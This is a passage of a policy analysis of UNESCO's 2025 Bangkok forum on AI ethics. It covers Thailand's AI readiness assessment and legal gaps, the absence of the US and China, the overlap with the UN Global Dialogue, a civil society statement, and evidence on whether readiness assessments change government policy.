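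Some regional work had taken place by then. Policymakers and regulators from nine countries, including Bangladesh, Indonesia and Vietnam, came to Thailand that June for a pilot course on AI governance. NSTDA (2026), the national science agency, says the course supports the development of the AIGPC. The course is close to what Sak proposed in 2024.

Paetongtarn also said in Bangkok that Thailand was developing a tool to track how UNESCO's member states were carrying out the Recommendation, but less has come of that promise. The idea may have grown out of a smaller ETDA project to build a dashboard tracking progress on AI ethics in Thailand. A dashboard for 194 countries would be far harder to build, because ETDA cannot make other governments supply the data. ETDA did not mention the tool when it described the AIGPC's work in June 2026.

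ETDA also wants UNESCO to recognise the AIGPC as a Category 2 centre, which is an institute that a member state runs and funds under UNESCO's auspices but that is not legally part of UNESCO. The Thai side had publicised this goal at the end of the forum. According to Thailand4's *ETDA Launches AI Governance Week 2026 From Policy to Practice* (2026), the process includes feasibility studies, committee reviews and an evaluation by UNESCO, and ETDA expects it to last into early 2028. Two other hosts of the forum, Slovenia and Saudi Arabia, already have AI institutes under UNESCO's auspices. One of these institutes, IRCAI, sent a speaker to the Bangkok conference (IRCAI, 2026).

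### What Thailand's readiness assessment found

UNESCO's *Thailand Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025) suggests that the centre will have a lot of work to do in Thailand. NECTEC led the assessment, the Thailand Development Research Institute analysed policy and drafted recommendations, and the European Union helped pay for it. Prasert's ministry presented Thailand as one of the first countries to act on the Recommendation in this way, though dozens of others had completed or begun an assessment.

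The project started on 4 December 2024, the day of the forum's launch event. The assessors surveyed and interviewed more than 30 institutions, held feedback sessions with 114 people in February 2025 and 89 in March, and in May presented their findings for checking. They list civil society among the institutions consulted, but mention only the public sector, companies and universities when describing who attended the two feedback sessions. This is a weakness because the method relies on consultation to test what a government reports about itself.

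The assessors found that Thailand was well connected but less prepared to use or supervise AI. More than 89% of people used the internet, but only 18% of firms used AI, while another 74% were preparing to. A 2024 survey by ETDA and NSTDA, reported by Bangkok Post, found nearly the same figures for firms, and found that only 16.5% of organisations had built AI ethics into their operations. The assessors recommended raising research and development spending from 1.21% of GDP to 2.5% by 2030, and estimated that the country was short of 80,000 AI professionals. Technical staff made up just 0.5% of the civil service, which would have to supervise AI.

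Thailand had no law specifically on AI, and its existing laws left several gaps. The Personal Data Protection Act lets people see, correct and delete their data but gives them no right to object to automated decisions. Public bodies do not have to tell people when they use AI to make a decision. Thai law does not sort AI systems by risk, and the country has no established framework for testing or certifying them. Developers cannot be sure whether copyright law allows them to train models on protected works.

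Government purchasing shows how such gaps combine. Suppose a ministry wants to spend 150 million baht on an AI system that decides which families receive a welfare payment. A special procurement committee must approve any computer project above 100 million baht. It considers whether the project is technically feasible and makes good use of money, but not how it might affect human rights, so it could approve a system that often misreads applications from speakers of minority languages. If the system cost 90 million baht, the ministry would not need the committee's approval. Some suppliers qualify for faster procurement by registering with the Digital Economy Promotion Agency, but that scheme covers only technical standards. If the system wrongly rejected a family, the family could not rely on a right to object to automated decisions, because the data protection law does not include one.

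The assessors recommended a procurement guideline in line with UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment, and cited Britain, which already has guidelines for buying AI. Under such a guideline, the ministry would examine the risks to applicants before signing a contract. But the assessors gave this recommendation a low priority and a timeline running to 2030, and did the same for the right to object to automated decisions. They gave high priority to data sharing and a national framework for assessing AI risks, both due by 2026. The risk framework could cover part of the problem, since they suggested building it into procurement. Even so, it is odd that they ranked the two measures most directly useful to the rejected family so low, after finding that opaque systems were spreading in public services.

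Thai officials had been promising rules for public agencies since before the assessment. In late 2024 ETDA planned to ask the cabinet to approve its AI governance guideline for the public sector, and at Bangkok AI Week in June 2025 it still planned to. The wider legal work was also unfinished in July 2026, when AI Governance Week included a discussion of the fourth draft of an AI regulation.

ETDA produced a Thai version of the Ethical Impact Assessment that week, as a playbook for organisations. A Thai-language review of the week on ThaiPR.NET (2026) lists its steps. An organisation sets out what the system is for, identifies the people it affects, assesses the risks, puts safeguards in place before using it, names someone responsible and monitors the results. The welfare ministry could follow these steps now, and would probably catch the language problem at the second or third step. But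 the playbook is guidance, so a ministry can still buy the system without doing the assessment.

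## Disputes over absences, representation and results

### The missing governments and companies

The Star reported that neither the American nor the Chinese government sent a delegation to Bangkok, and that OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek also stayed away. UNESCO had paid for the reporter's trip, but that hardly makes the report less credible, since the absences embarrassed UNESCO.

Nearly all of the most powerful AI comes from the United States and China. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. A handful of companies decide how to train and test the leading models, and ministers who met without them could not question them or win commitments from them.

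Microsoft, SAP and Salesforce reportedly did take part, and two of the three had signed the letter of commitment in Kranj. Zeng Yi came from Beijing, but as an academic he could not commit the Chinese government to anything. A month after the Bangkok forum, China's premier proposed a separate body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026.

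The better defence of the forum is that the countries attending still buy and regulate AI. Robert Opp, chief digital officer of the UN Development Programme, makes a similar argument in a foreword to the *Global Index on Responsible AI* by Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026), which assesses 135 countries. He writes that most governments deal with AI mainly as adopters, and that what they choose to buy determines whom it serves. Small countries can regulate AI too. A 2025 law in Uruguay requires digital platforms to disclose the main factors behind automated decisions about their workers, and lets workers suspended by an algorithm demand a written explanation.

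A delivery platform, however, needs couriers and customers in Uruguay, so it has to accept Uruguayan law. A company that sells access to a chatbot from California could leave so small a market without losing much. In a second foreword to the index, Vilas Dhar, who heads the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, similarly argues that poorer countries have the skill to write binding rules but lack bargaining power over technologies they cannot yet replace. He adds that the EU's AI Act alone accounts for about two-thirds of the enforceable protections that countries gained between the index's two editions. The countries in Bangkok would therefore have to act together to be large enough to bargain.

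Some of these governments had reasons to meet without the two powers. Wisit Wisitsora-At, the top civil servant in Thailand's digital ministry, told the South China Morning Post that his country would not take sides between them. But the defence of the forum depends on how these governments use their purchasing power. The absences would matter much less if several of them made the same demand of suppliers, such as an impact assessment before any sale to a welfare ministry, and Google or OpenAI changed its practice to comply, but no such case has come to light.

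### The American withdrawal

On 22 July 2025, less than four weeks after the forum closed, the United States announced its third withdrawal from UNESCO. A State Department spokesperson accused the agency of promoting "divisive social and cultural causes", according to Michigan Public (2025). South Asian Herald (2025) reported that the department also objected to UNESCO's emphasis on the UN's development goals and to its admission of Palestine as a member state. None of these complaints was about AI. Azoulay called the decision regrettable but expected.

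Under UNESCO's constitution, the US withdrawal takes effect on 31 December 2026. The United States remains a full member until then, so it was entitled to send a delegation to Bangkok, but it did not. It had taken part in the Kranj forum sixteen months earlier, under a different president, so its participation seems to depend on who is president. Its absence has limited practical effect, because the other states had adopted the Recommendation without it and American companies can still join UNESCO's business council.

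### Does the UN's Global Dialogue duplicate the forum?

The United States did send an official to a different UN meeting on AI, the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Katie Strickland, a White House science adviser, spoke there about adoption and economic growth. The UN General Assembly had created the Dialogue two months after the Bangkok forum. Estimates of its attendance range from 2,200 people to more than 4,200. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports 163 country delegations and over 60 ministers, compared with about 35 ministers in Bangkok.

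On paper, the two meetings overlap a good deal. The Dialogue's founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), includes AI's ethical implications, human rights, human oversight and help for countries that lack capacity in its mandate. UNESCO's forum covers all of these. A government with three officials working on AI could reasonably question sending one to the Dialogue in Geneva in July and another to the forum in Riyadh in September.

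In practice, the Dialogue and the forum do different jobs, and so far the Dialogue supports the forum more than it duplicates it. The Dialogue lasts at most two days a year and produces a co-chairs' summary that governments do not negotiate, according to Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*. It does not assess countries or train regulators. UNESCO also sits on the Dialogue's joint secretariat, and the resolution asks for existing UN mechanisms to be used. Tech Policy Press' *UN Reaches Consensus on AI* suggests that the UN's new scientific panel could draw on the RAM. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a legal analysis, treats the Dialogue as a place where existing approaches can meet, not as a replacement for them.

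According to the same analysis, the joint statement in Geneva by the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Japan's and Turkey's statements did not mention human rights either, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay mentioned them explicitly. Human rights and dignity come first among the Recommendation's values, so these omissions suggest that adopting it did not make human rights a shared starting point for later talks. But a country can leave a phrase out of a short speech without rejecting the idea, and Japan pays for many of UNESCO's country assessments.

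The next session, in New York in May 2027, should show more clearly how the two processes fit together, because its co-chairs must seek agreement on priorities. If governments ask for a new readiness tool, the UN will duplicate UNESCO's work, but if they ask for money to follow up countries' existing assessments, the Dialogue will strengthen that work. The General Assembly has not yet decided whether the Dialogue will continue after that session.

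### Who speaks for the forum?

The forum itself seems to have adopted no declaration. The Star mentions none, and UNESCO publicised its two new networks instead. The closest thing to one is *Seeding Ethical AI Stewardship for Shared Global Futures*, the statement from the two side events on 23 and 24 June. Mel Sellick of Arizona State University, who helped draft it, called it a "Statement from the Forum" in her announcement, *From Dialogue to Action* (Sellick, 2025). Its subtitle, "An Outcome Challenge of Two Integrated Side Events", is more accurate. The statement does not bind UNESCO or any government.

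Eight people wrote it. Besides Sellick they were:

- Fadi Daou of Globethics;
- Steven Hartman of the BRIDGES coalition;
- Surichai Wun'gaeo of Chulalongkorn University;
- Miwako Hosoda of Seisa University in Japan;
- Erika Robrahn-González, who works with a UNESCO chair at a Portuguese polytechnic;
- Janani Ramanathan of the World Academy of Art and Science;
- Raad Sharar of the Club of Rome.

None of them represented a company or a national government. Several had UNESCO connections (Surichai was a vice-president of the council that runs its social science programme), so the statement is easy to mistake for UNESCO's own.

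The drafters published the statement on 25 June, the day after the second event. That event's programme, Chulalongkorn University's *Seeding Ethical AI Stewardship for Shared Global Futures* (2025), already had the statement's title. It set aside twenty minutes for reflection and conclusions, and no time for participants to approve a text. The drafters probably had much of the wording ready before the event, and participants had little chance to change it.

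There is still a good case for such a statement. The programme included a panel of young people from Indigenous and community groups in Nepal, north-east India and northern Thailand, who would rarely get to speak at a ministerial session. Some of the 14 priorities in the BRIDGES Coalition's *Seeding Ethical AI Stewardship for Shared Global Futures* (2025) reflect such concerns. The drafters want communities to have a say in how others use their data, and local and Indigenous knowledge to guide the design of AI. They also want AI to reach a net zero carbon, water and ecological footprint and eventually to help restore damaged ecosystems. This last demand addresses a gap in policy, since Adams and colleagues found that only 27% of countries have any policy framework on AI's environmental effects, and that 83% of those frameworks are non-binding.

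Other priorities, such as building AI on human values, are too general to guide anyone. The drafters also say they are not seeking a single model of AI ethics, yet they call for harmonised AI laws without explaining which differences between countries should remain.

The partners make two modest commitments, neither with a deadline. They promise to explore how their priorities could help UNESCO refine the RAM, and to send it recommendations for a tool kit on "nature-positive" AI. In a submission to a UN commission on science and technology, UNESCO (2025) lists a revision of the RAM and a Nature Positive AI Toolkit among its current projects. New questions in the revised RAM questionnaire on, say, community control of data would be the first solid evidence that the statement had influenced anything official.

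A wider complaint in Bangkok was that many civil society groups cannot take part at all. According to Globethics (2025), Rachel Adams blamed the loss of American aid, while Daou blamed "systemic disempowerment", meaning a lack of skills, information and money, more than political resistance.

The index Adams and her colleagues later published gives some reason to doubt his ranking, because a group with money and expertise still needs a government willing to listen. Of the 135 countries, 73 had a national AI policy or equivalent, but the researchers found that governments had consulted civil society in drafting only 37 of them. Only 25 of the policies provide for civil society to take part or monitor afterwards. For the forum itself, UNESCO could answer much of the complaint by publishing how many of the 1,200 participants were from civil society, where they came from and who paid for their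 travel.

### Do readiness assessments change policy?

Zeng Yi's remark that countries agree on terms more easily than on measures still applied a year later. Participants at the Geneva Dialogue called for moving from abstract ethics to concrete implementation, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026).

UNESCO defends the RAM by arguing that a government cannot fix gaps it has not found. Its 2025 submission gives examples. In Chile, the assessment found that ministries coordinated poorly on data and that the country had no policy on AI and the environment. In Senegal, farming tools trained on data from French-speaking cities worked badly in the countryside and in local languages. In Kenya, 44% of people in towns had internet access, compared with only 17% of people in rural areas. UNESCO says such findings let it tailor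 its help to each country.

The Senegalese finding is the most useful of these because a ministry can act on it, by requiring suppliers to test their tools in Wolof before it buys them. The Kenyan figures describe a problem that the government could have found in its own statistics. All of the examples identify problems, but UNESCO does not say in these passages what Chile, Senegal or Kenya did next.

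Outside donors have paid for much of the work. The submission lists 15 countries under the McGovern Foundation's grants, 24 under Japan's and 18 under a European Commission project that also covers the Ethical Impact Assessment. If no country appears twice, that makes 57 of the 70 or more countries. Donor money lets poor countries take part, but it also lets a government agree to an assessment without spending much of its own, so the number of participants is a poor measure of their commitment. Dhar, whose foundation is among the main funders, writes in the index that the phase of principles and voluntary commitments was necessary but "is no longer enough".

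Scholars have criticised both the Recommendation and the RAM. *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025) argues that the Recommendation does not hold industry meaningfully accountable and does little to connect ethics teaching with the places where engineers build AI. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) classes the RAM as a diagnostic process for one country at a time, without a fixed scale for comparing policies. This is more a fair description than a fault, since UNESCO also calls the RAM a diagnostic tool, but it means that readers cannot tell from 70 reports which countries are improving. UNESCO planned to synthesise the completed assessments, support follow-up and refine the method, which would partly meet this objection. It also cites "global peer review" at the Bangkok forum as a safeguard, although governments comparing experiences in a plenary are a weak check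 on one another.

On the other side, *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) cites the Santiago Declaration, in which Latin American and Caribbean governments expressly aligned themselves with the Recommendation. That is evidence of influence on what governments say. The index is the best independent source on what they do, although it is not entirely separate from the forum, since Adams and one of her advisers, David Leslie, both spoke there.

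Adams and colleagues looked topic by topic for signs that governments were carrying out the AI policies they had adopted. They found them in 55% of cases worldwide, 66% in richer countries and 45% in poorer ones. In poorer countries, 78% of the cases rested on non-binding texts. Only 18% of all countries require public bodies to disclose the algorithms they use, so in most countries outsiders would struggle to check a government's answers on the RAM questionnaire.

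These figures support Zeng's point, but they do not show whether the RAM helps, because the researchers did not separate countries that had used it from those that had not. Individual success stories do not show this either. Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador* presents that country's RAM report as a step forward for its AI agenda. But El Salvador's national AI agency helped to produce the report, so the report cannot have led to the agency's creation. Gabon's committee and draft strategy did follow its assessment, but many governments were writing AI strategies at the time. Between the two editions of the index, the average number of topics covered by poorer countries rose from 2.5 to 4.7, so a country that added two topics after an assessment would only have kept pace with its peers.

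A fair test would compare similar countries with and without an assessment. Governments that volunteer early are probably keener on regulation to begin with, which would make the RAM look more effective than it is. Researchers could get around this problem because donors funded countries in batches. The McGovern Foundation, for example, funded four, then five, then six. Researchers could compare the first batch with the last before the last had started, and count binding rules, budgets and working oversight bodies instead of strategies. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), the index's methodology paper, matches most of the Recommendation's policy areas to indicators, so much of the data already exists. The current edition covers the period up to September 2025, three months after the Bangkok forum. The next will run to September 2027, which should give some of the governments that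 presented their assessments in Bangkok enough time to act on them.
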